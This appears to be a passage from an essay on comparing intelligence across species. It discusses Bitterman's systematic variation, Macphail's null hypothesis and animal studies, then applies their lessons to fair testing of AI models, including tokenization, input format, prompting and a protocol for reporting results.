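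AI systems are not on that tree, so the mistake of treating a cousin as an ancestor does not arise for them. The rest of the argument applies more strongly. Humans and chimpanzees had a common ancestor six to eight million years ago, which gives some reason to think that similar behaviour in the two comes from similar mechanisms. A language model and a cat have no common ancestor, so that reason is missing. If a cat passes one test of spatial memory, knowledge of other mammals helps predict how it will do on the next. When a model passes the same test, its results on other tests are much harder to predict without running them.

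It also follows that the animals are not milestones. A developer who plans to reach the level of a rat, then a cat, then a person assumes that abilities arrive in that order. But language models learn mostly from text that people wrote, and nothing about that process requires them to acquire a rat's abilities before a person's. If one study puts a system above rats in text mazes and another puts it below cats at planning movements, the two results together still don't place it between a rat and a cat. That would require a single order covering both tasks, which neither study would have established.

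## Separating intelligence from senses, motivation and way of life in animals

Even a comparison of a single ability can mislead, because an animal may do badly for unrelated reasons, such as not being hungry enough to try or having trouble seeing the cues. Comparative psychologists have argued for more than half a century about whether anyone can separate these contextual variables from intelligence.

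### Making a rat and a fish equally hungry

Suppose rats learn a task for food pellets and goldfish fail to learn it for worms. The fish may have been less hungry, but Bitterman (1975), in *The Comparative Analysis of Learning*, points out that nobody knows how to make the two species equally hungry. Equal hours without food won't work, because a cold-blooded fish uses energy much more slowly than a rat. There is also no way to equate the value of a pellet to a rat with the value of a worm to a goldfish.

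Bitterman's remedy, which he called systematic variation, was to vary conditions such as hunger instead of trying to equate them across species. For example, rats that get food on a random half of their training trials usually keep responding for longer after the food stops than rats that got food every time. But African mouthbreeders, a kind of fish, kept striking a target for longer if they had got food every time. To check whether hunger explained this difference, the experimenters kept some of the fish moderately hungry and others much hungrier. If weak hunger were responsible, the hungrier fish should have behaved more like rats, but the fish pattern appeared at both levels.

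This design also avoids comparing raw scores across species, such as how fast a mouthbreeder strikes its target and how fast a rat runs down an alley. It compares each group of fish with another group of equally hungry fish, so overall differences in speed or appetite mostly cancel out. The species differ in the direction of the effect.

An experimenter can vary the attractiveness of the reward, the effort of the response and the clarity of the cues in the same way, but the number of animals needed rises quickly. Five variables at four levels each make 4⁵ = 1,024 combinations, so testing ten animals per combination takes more than 10,000 animals of each species. Varying one variable at a time takes far fewer animals, but it misses effects that depend on a combination of variables, such as dim cues hindering only animals that are not very hungry.

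Bitterman accepts that experimenters will test only a sample of the combinations, and suggests ways to test fewer. If thorough searches find no sign of an effect in goldfish or pigeons, less work is needed to conclude that turtles lack it too, given their place on the evolutionary tree. The comparison species also has to show the effect reliably. Rats given extra training on a choice sometimes learn the reverse choice faster, but the effect usually fails to appear even in rats, so its absence in two experiments with fish is weak evidence that fish differ from rats.

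### Macphail's null hypothesis

Euan Macphail reviewed the published experiments on vertebrates and concluded in 1982 that none had demonstrated a difference in intelligence between any two non-human species. *The comparative psychology of intelligence* (Macphail, 1987) restates the case, covering both quantitative differences, where one species learns the same things more slowly, and qualitative differences, where one species has a mechanism that the other lacks. In every reported case, some difference in perception, motivation or movement might have produced the result. Macphail therefore proposed that non-human vertebrates do not differ in intelligence, as a null hypothesis to keep until evidence overturns it.

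Macphail's hypothesis that a frog is as intelligent as a monkey sounds absurd, but there is an argument for it. Much of animal learning seems to depend on forming associations, which lets an animal detect what causes what. Causes work the same way in a pond and a forest, so every vertebrate would need this capacity whatever its way of life. Humans are an exception because Macphail thinks they also have a capacity for language, which makes them far better at solving problems in general. He concedes that the evidence is far too thin for anyone to adopt the hypothesis with confidence.

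Past animal experiments support the hypothesis more than one might expect. In 1981 Bond and colleagues reported that pigeons did worse than rats in a radial maze, where an animal has to remember which arms it has already emptied of food. They took this as a sign of poor spatial memory, but Macphail suspected that the apparatus was responsible. When Roberts and Van Veldhuizen changed the maze and the training somewhat, their pigeons did as well as the rats in the original study. Similarly, mice showed no evidence of spatial memory in one enclosed maze, but did very well after experimenters turned off the overhead lights and removed the doors and covers from the arms.

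Goldfish are a harder case. Rats that have been running for 256 food pellets slow down sharply when the reward drops to 16, and end up slower than rats that have only ever had 16. Goldfish that have been swimming for 40 worms do not slow down when the reward drops to four. Bitterman at first inferred that fish do not expect rewards and only attach responses to stimuli.

Bitterman's own later experiment undermined that explanation. Goldfish learned to touch a target with their noses when it showed a line on a coloured background, for example horizontal on red and vertical on green. They then learned which line earned food when the background was black, and after that which colour earned food when there was no line. They learned the colours faster if the rewarded colour had originally appeared with the rewarded line. The fish must have linked colours with lines, so they can associate one stimulus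 with another, not only a stimulus with a response.

But goldfish still didn't slow down when their reward shrank, except in two studies whose methods both sides thought poor. Macphail notes that rats also fail to slow down under some conditions, for example when the reward in a runway changes from a strong sugar solution to a weak one. In a commentary printed with Macphail's paper, Bitterman answers that goldfish have failed to show the effect with several foods and several kinds of response. Toads and turtles behave like goldfish, while monkeys, chimpanzees and two species of marsupial behave like rats.

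I think Bitterman has the stronger argument here, because unrelated accidents with food and apparatus would be unlikely to produce differences that follow the branches of the evolutionary tree. The groups probably do differ, but it is much less clear that they differ in intelligence. A goldfish that keeps swimming at the same speed for a smaller meal is not making a mistake, and Bitterman accepts that whatever goldfish lack may not be a learning mechanism.

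### Can anything refute it?

Edmund Fantino, another commentator, called the hypothesis "almost inviolate in principle". Whenever one species fails a task, a defender can say that it would have succeeded with some untried food, cue or apparatus, and nobody can try them all.

Macphail replied that this is logically possible but is not what has happened. Reported differences usually went away because a later experiment failed to find them, not because someone imagined an excuse. Macphail also accepts one difference, between humans and all other animals, and asks which contextual variable anyone could change to teach a dolphin differential calculus. The hypothesis can therefore be rejected if the gap is large enough. For a modest gap, such as one between a rat and a cat, Macphail asks for a series of failures under varied conditions but never says how many. Without a number fixed in advance,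 the two sides can disagree forever about the same results.

Patricia Goldman-Rakic and Todd Preuss complained that when species B does worse than species A, researchers change the test until B does well, then announce that the two have the same capacity. But the changes may have let B succeed without that capacity. Timothy Johnston pointed out, for example, that the supposedly minor changes to the pigeon maze test included extended training in graduated steps. The pigeons' better scores still show that the first result didn't prove poor memory, but they don't show that pigeons and rats remember places equally well or in the same way.

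A related objection is that calling Macphail's hypothesis "null" does not make it the default. Juan Delius compared Macphail's reasoning to the argument that cigarettes are harmless because nobody has proved them harmful. Nobody has shown that all vertebrates are equally intelligent either. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that a statistical null hypothesis is privileged because of how an experiment is designed. A broad claim about animal minds has no such privilege and needs its own support. Macphail's argument about causes gives a reason to expect that species share an ability to learn associations, but it hardly shows that they have no other mental abilities.

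Some of the disagreement is about what counts as intelligence. Donald Dewsbury noted that rodents come much closer to primates when a problem uses smells instead of pictures. Macphail would say that rodents do worse with pictures because of their eyesight and are no less intelligent for it, just as a blind person is not. Goldman-Rakic and Preuss doubt that perception and intelligence separate so cleanly. This matters because ranking claims often don't specify which perceptual skills count as part of an ability. If "understanding the physical world" includes picking objects out of a cluttered scene, good vision is part of the ability. If it means only reasoning about objects once the subject has picked them out, vision is a contextual variable whose influence the tester has to remove.

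### Two ways round the problem

Researchers can test whether the apparatus caused an animal's failure by giving the same animal an easier problem in it. Thomas's *Overcoming contextual variables, negative results, and Macphail's null hypothesis* describes rats that worked through 300 problems in which they had to choose the odd one out. Each problem used new stimuli and lasted five trials. On the first trial only the idea of oddness could help, but by the second a rat could have learned which stimulus earned food. The rats soon did better than chance on second trials but stayed at chance on first trials throughout.

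The second-trial scores show that the rats could perceive the stimuli and make the response, and that they wanted the reward, so none of these explains the failure on first trials. Macphail objected that a contextual variable can affect one task but not another. Two groups of pigeons learned to choose between red and green, one with lit keys to peck and the other with lit food trays. The groups made similar numbers of errors at first, but when the experimenters kept reversing which colour was rewarded, the food-tray group made far fewer. Learning about particular stimuli may have worked so well for the rats that they ignored oddness, and Macphail suggested using each set of stimuli only once.

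Thomas also had trouble publishing the result, partly because it was negative. If journals prefer successes, they will publish too few of the failures that Macphail asks for, and species will look more alike than they are.

Kamil's alternative was to use several different tests instead of perfecting one, and this approach guided the research on Arizona's seed-storing birds. A sceptic who attributes a species' better results to something other than ability then needs a separate explanation for each test, and every explanation has to favour that same species. Using several tests also takes much less work than trying a thousand versions of one task.

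Kamil's approach works only to the extent that the tests have different weaknesses. If nutcrackers tolerate captivity better than jays, every indoor test will favour them, which is why the colour test, where they had no lead, was so useful. The approach also has no rule for handling conflicting results, such as those from Gould-Beierle's maze, where nutcrackers did worse than two species of jay and no better than jackdaws, which do not store food.

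Researchers have since mostly disagreed with Macphail. *Macphail's Null Hypothesis of Vertebrate Intelligence*, a review of research on birds, argues that species do differ in intelligence and that some of what birds do goes beyond associative learning. Other researchers have compromised, proposing that vertebrates share the same kinds of ability but differ in how carefully an experimenter must arrange the conditions for an ability to appear. On that view, the amount of help an animal needs is itself a result, though experimenters rarely report it as one. The dispute is easier to judge in particular experiments.

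### Self-control in 36 species

MacLean and colleagues (2014) gave two tests of self-control to 567 animals from 36 species. In the cylinder task, an animal first learned to take food from an opaque tube by reaching in at an open end. The experimenters then replaced the tube with a transparent one, so the animal had to resist reaching straight for the visible food and go to the open end instead. Its score was the proportion of ten trials in which it did this on its first attempt.

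In the A-not-B task, the animal found food several times under the same container, A. The experimenter then moved the food from A to another container, B, while the animal watched. An animal that went back to A failed. Absolute brain size best predicted performance across species, and the great apes did very well.

The sample included few birds and no ravens. Kabadayi and colleagues (2016) gave the cylinder task to ravens, jackdaws and New Caledonian crows. The ravens scored 100%, the same as the chimpanzees in the earlier study, and the other two species each scored above 90%. All three have brains many times smaller than an ape's, so brain size is a poor predictor of how crows and ravens do on this task. Ravens and chimpanzees may still differ in self-control, because both got the maximum score and a harder test might separate them.

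The A-not-B task has a different problem, which is that an animal must follow a human hand as it carries food from one place to another. Primates might find this easier than birds do because they have hands themselves. Jelbert and colleagues (2016) tested New Caledonian crows before and after training. Some crows learned to track food that a person moved by hand, while others practised an unrelated choice task that also required them to hold back a response. The crows trained to follow the hand were more likely to pass. If the crows had been failing from lack of self-control, the other training should have helped at least as much.

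This is a very clean example of systematic variation because the experimenters named the suspected contextual variable, changed it, and gave a comparison group training aimed at the rival explanation. It is good evidence that we can learn little about a crow's self-control from its failure on the original task. It doesn't show that brain size is irrelevant to self-control, or that hand-following explains the failures of the other non-primates, since each species would need the same training to test that. But a ranking of 36 species by their average score on the two tasks is partly a ranking of how well they watch people's hands.

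### Chimpanzees and children

Herrmann and colleagues (2007) gave a set of tests now known as the Primate Cognition Test Battery to 106 chimpanzees, 32 orangutans and 105 children aged two and a half. The physical tasks covered space, quantities and causes, for example, finding a reward after the experimenter had moved it or choosing the larger of two amounts. The social tasks covered learning from a demonstration, communicating, and understanding what another individual was attending to or trying to do.

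On the physical tasks, children and chimpanzees both averaged about 68%, and orangutans 59%. On the social tasks, children averaged about 74% and both ape species about a third. Herrmann and colleagues concluded that humans have evolved special social skills that let them learn from their culture, and that young children are not simply more intelligent than apes in every area.

David Leavens, Kim Bard and William Hopkins object that the groups differed in much more than species. The children had grown up in families, with people who pointed at things and talked to them, while the apes lived in sanctuaries and many were orphans. During testing, the children sat in a room with the experimenter and a parent, while the apes faced the experimenter through a barrier. Leavens and colleagues argue that because so many other differences coincided with the difference in species, nobody can tell which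 one produced the gap.

A good reply is that the same apes matched or came close to the children on the physical tasks, where fear of strangers, low motivation or general deprivation should also have lowered their scores. In 2008, Michael Tomasello and Josep Call, two of the researchers behind the battery, defended comparisons between captive apes and children against similar criticism. Captive apes learn to point, unlike wild ones, so life around people should, if anything, have helped the apes.

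The reply rules out a general handicap but not one that affects only some tasks. Living in a sanctuary may do little harm to an ape's grasp of quantities and still leave it with far less practice than a child in reading human gestures, which several of the social tasks require. A barrier is also likely to matter more when the animal has to interact with the person on the other side than when it only has to choose a cup. Macphail found the same weakness in Thomas's method, since success on one task rules out the apparatus as a cause of failure only for tasks that depend on it in the same way.

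The best way to test the effect of rearing is to change it. Russell and colleagues (2011) compared apes raised in ordinary zoo or laboratory conditions with apes raised in close communication with people. The second group did better overall, especially on communication, and its scores were similar to those published for the children. Apes raised this way are rare and have had unusual lives, so the comparison can't show exactly how much of the gap comes from rearing. The matching experiment would be to raise children the way sanctuary apes grow up, which would be unethical.

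In Herrmann and colleagues' study, which used large samples, the children did much better than the sanctuary apes on the social tasks. The gap could plausibly reflect an evolved difference between the species, but the test battery alone can't establish that. The result would therefore be a poor basis for ranking chimpanzees as a species below two-year-olds in social understanding.

### Dogs and the moving container

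The dogs that followed the container instead of the reward were being tested for object permanence, the understanding that a thing still exists when it is out of sight. A dog could fail this test because it lost track of the hidden reward, or because a container that had just held food was hard to ignore.

Voudouris and colleagues cite Müller and colleagues (2014) as evidence that the container distracts dogs. That study separated distraction from difficulty following hidden movements by letting the dogs see where the reward went. The experimenter used a container in some trials but not in others. A dog that can't follow hidden movements should do well in both, since nothing important is hidden. The dogs searched less accurately when the experimenter used the container, so the container lowers scores even when dogs don't have to follow a hidden movement.

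This removes a reason to think that dogs lack object permanence, but it is not evidence that they have it. Good scores call for caution too, because only two of the 42 dogs that began the same study passed control conditions in which the experimenter also pretended to place the reward at other locations.

Better positive evidence comes from Miller and colleagues (2009), who hid food in one of two containers at the ends of a beam and then turned the beam, instead of moving a container behind a screen. Dogs found the food after a quarter turn but not after a half turn. A half turn puts each container where the other one was, so a dog that remembers the old position will go to the wrong one. Dogs also failed when they could not see which way the beam had turned, so they were probably not just smelling the food.

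Dogs can probably keep track of a hidden object in simple cases, but they lose track when a stronger cue points elsewhere. Anyone ranking dogs against apes or children would have to decide whether resisting that cue is part of object permanence. If it is, the original test was less unfair than it looks, but if it is part of self-control, the early conclusion about dogs was wrong. That decision depends on how the tester defines object permanence, so it can't be made from the scores.

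### Why a failure is weaker evidence than a success

An animal will fail a test that doesn't suit it, even if it has the ability being tested. If the experimenter has ruled out luck and simpler ways of succeeding, an animal without the ability will usually fail any test of it. Failures therefore have more possible causes than successes do.

Suppose that a species with an ability passes half of the versions of a test, because the other half are unsuitable for it, and that a species without the ability passes only 5%. One pass then multiplies the odds that a species has the ability by 0.5/0.05 = 10, while one failure multiplies them by 0.5/0.95, or about 0.53. It takes four independent failures to outweigh a single pass, and failures are often not independent. Ten studies in which dogs fail with the same moving container might count for little more than one failure.

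Systematic variation improves this by finding versions of the test that suit the species. If the species would pass 95% of the time when it has the ability, a failure divides the odds that it has the ability by 19 and a pass multiplies them by 19, so both results are equally informative. Justifying the 95% is difficult, but it helps to test the species on an easier problem with the same cues, movements and reward, as with Thomas's rats, or to vary its hunger, as with the mouthbreeders. When one species has failed across a wide range of conditions and another has passed across a similarly wide range, it is reasonable to believe that they differ in something other than those conditions, though it may not be the ability the experimenter had in mind.

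The evidential advantage of a success depends just as much on the controls. In the first calculation, if a species without the ability would pass half of the time by a simpler route, a pass would not change the odds that the tested species has the ability. Concern about simpler routes is also behind Morgan's canon, an old rule against crediting animals with higher mental processes when lower ones would explain their behavior.

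To rank one species above another, a researcher needs a failure, or at least a lower score, from the other species, and the ranking can be no more secure than the explanation of that lower score. Macphail points out that if chimpanzees could learn a language, we still wouldn't know whether they were more intelligent than pigeons until someone had made a serious attempt to teach pigeons. Attempts to teach pigeons can have surprising results. In 1984 Epstein and colleagues got pigeons to solve a version of Köhler's problem in which an animal has to stand on a box to reach a banana, although critics doubt that it was the same problem for a pigeon.

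## Giving an AI system a fair version of the test

Like the pigeons that did badly in one maze and well in another, an AI model can do badly on one version of a test and well on another. In *Reading, Not Thinking*, Sun, Yuan and colleagues (2026) gave school maths problems to Qwen3-VL-8B, a small model that accepts both text and images. It solved 93.6% of the problems as text, but only 30.7% as pictures of the same words. A tester who had used only the pictures would have concluded that the model was bad at maths.

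Features of an AI system's interface can lower its score, much as hunger or dim cues lower an animal's. Testers have a large advantage over Bitterman because they can restart a model from the same state and change a single feature, whereas a pigeon remembers the last version of the maze. Testing every combination of conditions, which was impractical with animals, is therefore often practical with a text model.

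### Firestone's case for equal constraints

Firestone (2020) argues in *Performance vs. competence in human–machine comparisons* that researchers should treat machines as psychologists treat infants. Babies drop toys as though they knew nothing about gravity, but they stare longer at an object that floats without support, so they probably know something about gravity but lack the motor control to act on it. Firestone suggests giving the machine human limits, giving people the machine's limits, or giving each a different task when equal conditions are impossible.

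An image-recognition network can mistake a cat for a dog after changes to the picture that are too small for a person to see. Voudouris, Cheke and Schulz (2025), in *Bringing comparative cognition approaches to AI systems*, compare such errors with Clever Hans, because they suggest that networks rely on superficial features. But if the eye never picks up the changes, people's immunity to them shows little about how the mind recognises a cat. Elsayed and colleagues gave several networks some of the eye's limits by putting a model of the retina in front of them, then looked for changes that still fooled them. People who saw the altered cats briefly also found them more doglike. Networks may still depend on texture more than people do, but these errors are weaker evidence of that than they first seemed.

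Zhou and Firestone tested people under a machine's limits. They used patterns that look meaningless but that a network labels "crossword puzzle" or "bagel". The network has to choose from a fixed list, and people who also had to choose from a few labels picked the network's answer more often than they would have by chance. *What do adversarial images tell us about human vision?* disputes their statistical approach, though its reanalysis still found some agreement above chance.

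Firestone gives an example of adapting the task, in which people and networks identify objects from small patches cut from photographs. People recognise the object until the patch shrinks past a certain size, then suddenly fail, while networks seemed to get worse gradually. But the original experimenters had selected the patches using people's responses. When Funke and colleagues selected patches using the networks' responses, the networks failed suddenly too.

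Some differences remain even when the test is fair. Kim and colleagues trained nine image networks to judge whether two shapes were the same, and all stayed at or near chance. The networks chose between the same two answers as people, and the images were very simple, so Firestone takes the failure as a real difference between people and those networks. The result is not evidence about the much more capable models of 2026.

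Only part of this advice works with animals. A person can choose from a machine's list of labels, but a rat can't read a map drawn in text characters. Researchers mostly have to adjust the AI's version of the test or use different tasks, so the comparison depends more on their judgement that two different tasks test the same ability.

### What to vary

These are the main AI counterparts of contextual variables, with a way to test each.

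| Suspected cause | What to change | Result that would point to it, not to a missing ability |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Tokenization | Cut the same text into different units | Errors fall although the wording is identical |
| Input format | Give the same problem as text and as an image | The model solves its own transcription of problems that it failed as images |
| Image quality | Vary font and resolution, and test reading separately | Scores fall along with reading accuracy |
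| Available actions | Let the model choose a route instead of producing every move | It chooses good routes, but also fails to carry out routes that the tester supplies |
| Memory | Lengthen the record of past events or allow notes | Errors cluster where the relevant event has dropped out of the record |
| Prompt | Use several wordings, and match the practice given to the animals or people | The failure disappears under wordings that reveal no more about the solution |
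| Number of attempts | Score first attempts, then an equal fixed number for each side | One side's lead disappears when the numbers are equal |
| Effort or refusal | Ask for written working, raise the limit on reasoning, and count refusals separately | Errors cluster in refusals and very short answers, and fall when the model does more work |

The memory row needs care when the test is meant to measure memory. A pigeon in a matching task has to remember a red disc that has gone dark. If the word "red" is still in the model's prompt, the model only has to look it up, and a five-second delay makes no difference. A fairer version would remove the word and leave the model only its own notes, or put other material between the word and the model's choice and measure how accuracy changes. Notes still differ from a pigeon's memory, so the tester should say which of them the score measures.

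### Tokenization

Before a language model receives text, software cuts it into tokens, which may be whole words, parts of words or groups of digits. The model processes each token as a single unit rather than letter by letter. Llama 3.1 cuts long numbers into groups of three from the left, so 1000000 becomes 100, 000 and 0. People group digits from the right, as in 1,000,000, so that the groups correspond to thousands and millions.

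Zheng, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Broken Tokens?*, gave the 8-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.1 a thousand additions and subtractions of ten-digit numbers. The model got 36.5% right when the digits were grouped in the usual way and 70.2% when they were grouped from the right. It was not retrained, and the new grouping contains no hint about the answers. The standard format therefore hid the model's ability to answer about a third of the questions.

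Tokenization is a weak explanation for models' well-known difficulty with counting letters in words like "strawberry". Giving one model each letter separately raised its counting score only from 66.5% to 73.5%. In *CharBench*, Uzan and Pinter (2025) tested seven models and found almost no correlation between the number of tokens in a word and whether the models counted a letter correctly (−0.05 on average). The correlation with the number of times the letter occurred was stronger (−0.31). But when the models had to say where in a word a letter first appeared, they did worse if it was inside a long token (−0.23).

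*From Early Encoding to Late Suppression* (2026) reports that models count letters better in words made of fewer tokens, but such words also tend to be shorter. *Orthographic Constraint Satisfaction and Human Difficulty Alignment in Large Language Models* (2025) separates token count from word length in a related task, finding words that satisfy spelling constraints. Within a family of models, token count did not help predict performance once word length was taken into account. A tester who attributes a model's failure to tokenization should therefore show that tokenization matters for that task.

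### Images and effort

Qwen3-VL-8B could read the pictures of maths problems. When Sun and colleagues had it transcribe each picture and then gave it the transcription as a new problem, it solved 94.8%. Its answers averaged 617 characters for text and 32 for images, so it was mostly skipping the calculation when it was given a picture. After the researchers trained it to write out its working for images as it did for text, its image score rose to 92.7%. Its earlier failures on images resemble those of an animal that isn't trying more than those of an animal that can't see the test.

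Changing only the font in the images shifted accuracy by as much as 38 percentage points, and a handwriting font lowered it the most. Yet two models the researchers checked could transcribe the handwriting with few mistakes, and their misreadings did not predict which questions they got wrong. On a set of science questions, most models could handle images at half the normal resolution but did much worse below that.

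AI systems sometimes do better with images than with text. GPT-5.2 did about equally well on the maths problems in both formats (95.8% as text, 96.5% as images), but on questions about scientific articles it scored 51.9% with text and 77.3% with page images. In *Think Visually, Reason Textually* (2025), models that had to work out the rule behind a grid puzzle did 3.2% better on average when they saw the grids as images. A tester who draws a maze in text characters, as Bugaud did, can't assume that this format is neutral.

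A model can also put in more effort without writing out its working. Millière and Rathkopf (2024), in *Anthropocentric bias in language model evaluation*, describe an experimental model that can repeat its internal computation before answering. In one question, someone making lamps by putting glow sticks in jars has to buy larger jars because something is too big, and the model has to identify what. It favoured "jars" after few repetitions and "glow sticks", the correct answer, after more. Testing a model at two or more levels of effort is like testing moderately hungry and very hungry fish. If the model fails at every level, lack of effort becomes a poor explanation.

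Refusals are easier to identify, but it is also easy to score them wrongly. If a model declines a task whose wording mentions shocking a rat, counting this as a failed trial would confuse an effect of the developer's safety training with a lack of the ability under test. Rewriting the task in neutral words should remove the refusals if the wording caused them.

### Side demands and smaller models

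Difficulties like these do not affect all models equally. Hu and Frank (2024) call them task demands, meaning challenges in a test that are unrelated to the ability it is supposed to measure. In *Auxiliary task demands mask the capabilities of smaller language models*, they compared more and less demanding tests of the same ability in 13 models with 1 billion to 70 billion parameters, the numbers adjusted during training.

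To test grammar, for example, they used pairs of sentences that differed in one feature, such as one containing "that chair" and one containing "that chairs". In the less demanding test, they checked whether the model assigned a higher probability to the grammatical sentence, without asking it anything. In the more demanding test, they asked the model to answer 1 or 2 to show which sentence was more grammatically correct. They made a similar comparison for predicting the last word of a passage. For two kinds of reasoning, they compared having the model choose between given answers with having it produce its own.

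Models generally did worse on the demanding versions, and the gap tended to be larger in smaller models. This relationship with size was statistically significant for grammar, word prediction and analogies, but not for puzzles with a tempting wrong answer. One model tested at ten stages of its training also showed a larger gap early on.

Guessing could explain part of the analogy result. A model with no ability will get some multiple-choice questions right by luck but almost no open ones, so weak models will show a gap even if side demands have no effect. The word prediction task avoids this problem because Hu and Frank compared the probabilities of the correct word, not the number of correct choices. This task also gave a clearer result than grammar (p = 0.005, against 0.046), so it is probably their best evidence.

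An awkward test format can undermine the claim that models reach the level of a rat only at a certain size. If every model faces the same format, the apparent threshold may be the size at which models can cope with it, and smaller models might already have the ability being tested.

### Anthropocentric bias

Millière and Rathkopf complain that researchers readily doubt a model's high scores but much less often ask whether a model with a low score might still be competent. They define anthropocentric bias as holding models to human standards without justifying those standards, and they describe two forms. Auxiliary oversight is assuming that failing a test always means the model lacks the ability. Mechanistic chauvinism is assuming that a model doesn't really have the ability if it succeeds by a different method from people.

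One example of auxiliary oversight involves sentences with clauses nested inside other clauses. Lakretz and colleagues found that people matched verbs to subjects in such sentences better than language models did. Lampinen pointed out that the people had received instructions, training and feedback, while the models had received none of these. When Lampinen put a few examples in the prompt, the models did as well as people or better. A comparison between AI systems and trained pigeons could easily repeat this mistake.

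Millière and Rathkopf argue against mechanistic chauvinism by imagining a model that adds numbers by an unfamiliar but general procedure. This model can add, even if people add differently. A model that relies on an enormous table of memorised sums can't, because it will fail on any sum outside the table. The criterion is whether the method works on new cases. One could object that human thought is the right standard, because people are the only undisputed example of thinking with language and models learn from human text. Millière and Rathkopf accept human thought as a place to start looking but not as a requirement. Their position seems right for deciding whether a model passes a test, but a different method is still a reason not to assume that the model's next result will resemble a person's or a cat's.

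Ibrahim and Cheng (2025), in *Thinking beyond the anthropomorphic paradigm benefits LLM research*, also question whether benchmarks made for people suit language models at all. Cameron Buckner argues in *The Comparative Psychology of Artificial Intelligence* that critics often score machines against an inflated idea of human competence. The same could happen in comparisons with animals if the standard were a cat's most graceful leap instead of its usual one.

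### When the tester does the solving

Goldman-Rakic and Preuss complained about changing a test until the weaker species passes. Their complaint applies even more strongly to AI models, because a tester can try hundreds of prompts in an afternoon.

In *Assessing mentalization in humans and large language models* (Sohail, Zhong and colleagues, 2026), whether people outperformed GPT-4.1 in one game depended on the prompt. The player is an employee who chooses between working and shirking, while a computer opponent chooses whether to inspect. GPT-4.1 averaged 18.5 points per round, significantly fewer than people did. When the prompt asked it to predict the opponent's choice before making its own, it averaged 27.8, which was not significantly different from people's average.

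With the better prompt, DeepSeek's earnings rose from 18.0 to 25.1 and Gemini 2.0 Flash's from 14.2 to 22.4. Accurate prediction can't explain those gains, because DeepSeek predicted its opponent's choices no better than chance and Gemini did worse than chance. GPT-4.1's predictions were better than chance, but at least for DeepSeek and Gemini, higher earnings are poor evidence of the ability to anticipate an opponent, which the game was meant to measure. Across the groups, players who changed their choice more often tended to earn more, so the prompt may have worked by making the models less repetitive.

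Hu and Frank distinguish a purer test from an easier one. Regrouping digits makes an arithmetic test purer because it reveals nothing about the sums. Telling a model which lever gives food makes a learning test easier because it removes what the model had to learn. Advice such as "predict your opponent first" falls between the two, since it supplies part of a strategy. A useful control is to give the same help to a simple program or a much weaker model that lacks the ability. If that system also passes, the help was enough to produce the score.

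A fair test may also need to give the model tools. In one kind of analogy problem, ABC changes to ABE and the model has to change MNO in the same way. Lewis and Mitchell found that models did worse when the problem used a shuffled alphabet, and concluded that the models lacked a general ability to reason by analogy. Webb and colleagues replied that the shuffled version requires counting positions in the alphabet, which the models could not do reliably without running code. Millière and Rathkopf find this reply plausible, since people can look back at the alphabet and may hardly notice the counting. To check, a researcher could ask the model for the letter two places after M in the shuffled alphabet, with no analogy involved. A model that fails this should get a counting tool before anyone judges its analogies. If it passes but still fails the analogies, trouble with counting does not explain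 the failure.

Testers can also help a system without reporting it by allowing more attempts. The system in *Modality-Driven Search with Holistic Trace Judging for ARC-AGI-2* (2026) collects candidate solutions to visual puzzles from Gemini, GPT and Opus models, so its score is for the combined system, not for any one model. If the system picks the final answer, that choice is part of its performance, but if the tester picks whichever candidate is correct, the tester has supplied information that an animal making one choice never gets.

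### Pretraining, evolution and lifetime learning

A model and a rat start a test with different histories, and no interface can change that. Before the first trial, the model has been through pretraining, its initial learning from text, while the rat has an evolved brain and perhaps a few months of life. To compare how quickly they learn, a tester would have to decide what counts as experience for each.

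If pretraining counts as the model's lifetime, the model has trained on far more data than any rat could experience, so equal scores after equal practice would make the rat look like the more efficient learner. If pretraining counts as evolution, the model starts the test like a newborn and only what it learns during the test counts, so equal scores would make the two look equally efficient.

Pretraining partly resembles both evolution and a lifetime of learning. Like evolution, it happens before the subject meets the task and shapes how the subject will learn. But genes don't carry memories of particular events, whereas a pretrained model may have stored facts about mazes and even about the experiment itself. An animal can also store such facts during its lifetime, but it learns largely by acting and seeing what happens, not by predicting text that others wrote.

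It is therefore better to compare pretraining with neither, and to avoid claims that depend on the choice. A tester can compare what trained subjects can do without converting pages of text into months of life. Pigeons in delayed matching tasks, for example, are also highly trained, so their final accuracy can be compared with a model's. To compare learning speed, the tester should use new stimuli, count trials from the start of the test, and describe the animals' and the model's histories separately. Even then, the result applies only to learning by subjects with those histories.

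The image networks that couldn't judge sameness show how much the starting point matters. In one problem, people needed six examples, while the best network was no better than chance after a million. The comparison leaves out everything people had seen before the first example. Firestone mentions that ducklings can do similar tasks. Ducklings have seen very little, so long practice is probably not necessary, though an evolved brain could still explain the difference.

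Researchers can control a model's training more closely than an animal's ancestry. *LongTail-Swap* (2025) trains small models from scratch on either 10 million or 100 million words. Models that processed whole words as units scored 61.1% on a grammar test after training on the smaller amount and 73.8% after training on the larger. Similar experiments could show how a model's maze score depends on the text it was trained on, although results from such small models may not carry over to a system like Claude.

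### Runs and individuals

Twenty cats have different genes and histories, whereas twenty runs of one model come from the same trained network and differ mainly through random choices in producing the output. Sohail and colleagues report 2,099 language-model participants and 251 people, but the models came from only four families. Their many runs estimate precisely how GPT-4.1 behaves with a particular prompt, although for a claim about language models in general, the sample size is closer to four than to 2,099.

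Runs also tend to vary less than individuals. *COGGYM* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) found that a model's repeated answers were "sharply peaked". This can make a difference look enormous in the statistics psychologists use. The new prompt raised GPT-4.1's payoff by 9.3 points, which came to 6.3 standard deviations because runs with the same prompt differed by only about 1.5 points. The 6.3 figure reflects the consistency of the runs as much as the importance of the change.

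More runs can't correct for an unusual maze or a badly worded prompt, because every run has the same problem. The tester should create many mazes and several wordings, and test more than one model if the claim is about models in general. The animals tested also need to represent the population the claim is about. A standard set without testing real subjects can be misleading. For *On Benchmarking Human-like Intelligence in Machines*, Ying, Collins and colleagues (2025) gave 117 people questions from nine AI benchmarks, and they agreed with the official answers only about 70% of the time on average. A benchmark that assumed people would score 100% would have wrongly ranked them above a model that scored 80%.

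### A protocol for reporting results

Wu and colleagues generate the human and AI versions of an experiment from a single specification, which makes differences between them easier to spot. Cowley, Natter and colleagues (2022), in *A framework for rigorous evaluation of human performance*, similarly argue that accurate claims about algorithms depend on rigorous comparisons with people. An animal test can't use identical instructions, but a report can still set out both versions side by side:

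1. Name the exact model version, the test dates and the settings, including any limit on reasoning.
2. Publish the whole interface: the input as the model received it, the prompt, the allowed actions and tools, the memory, the number of attempts and the rule for choosing a final answer.
3. Develop the interface on practice tasks, then fix it before the real test. Report the scores from the first version as well as the final one.
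4. List each form of help, what it reveals about the solution, and how a simple program or weaker model does with it.
5. Count refusals, unreadable answers and wrong answers separately.
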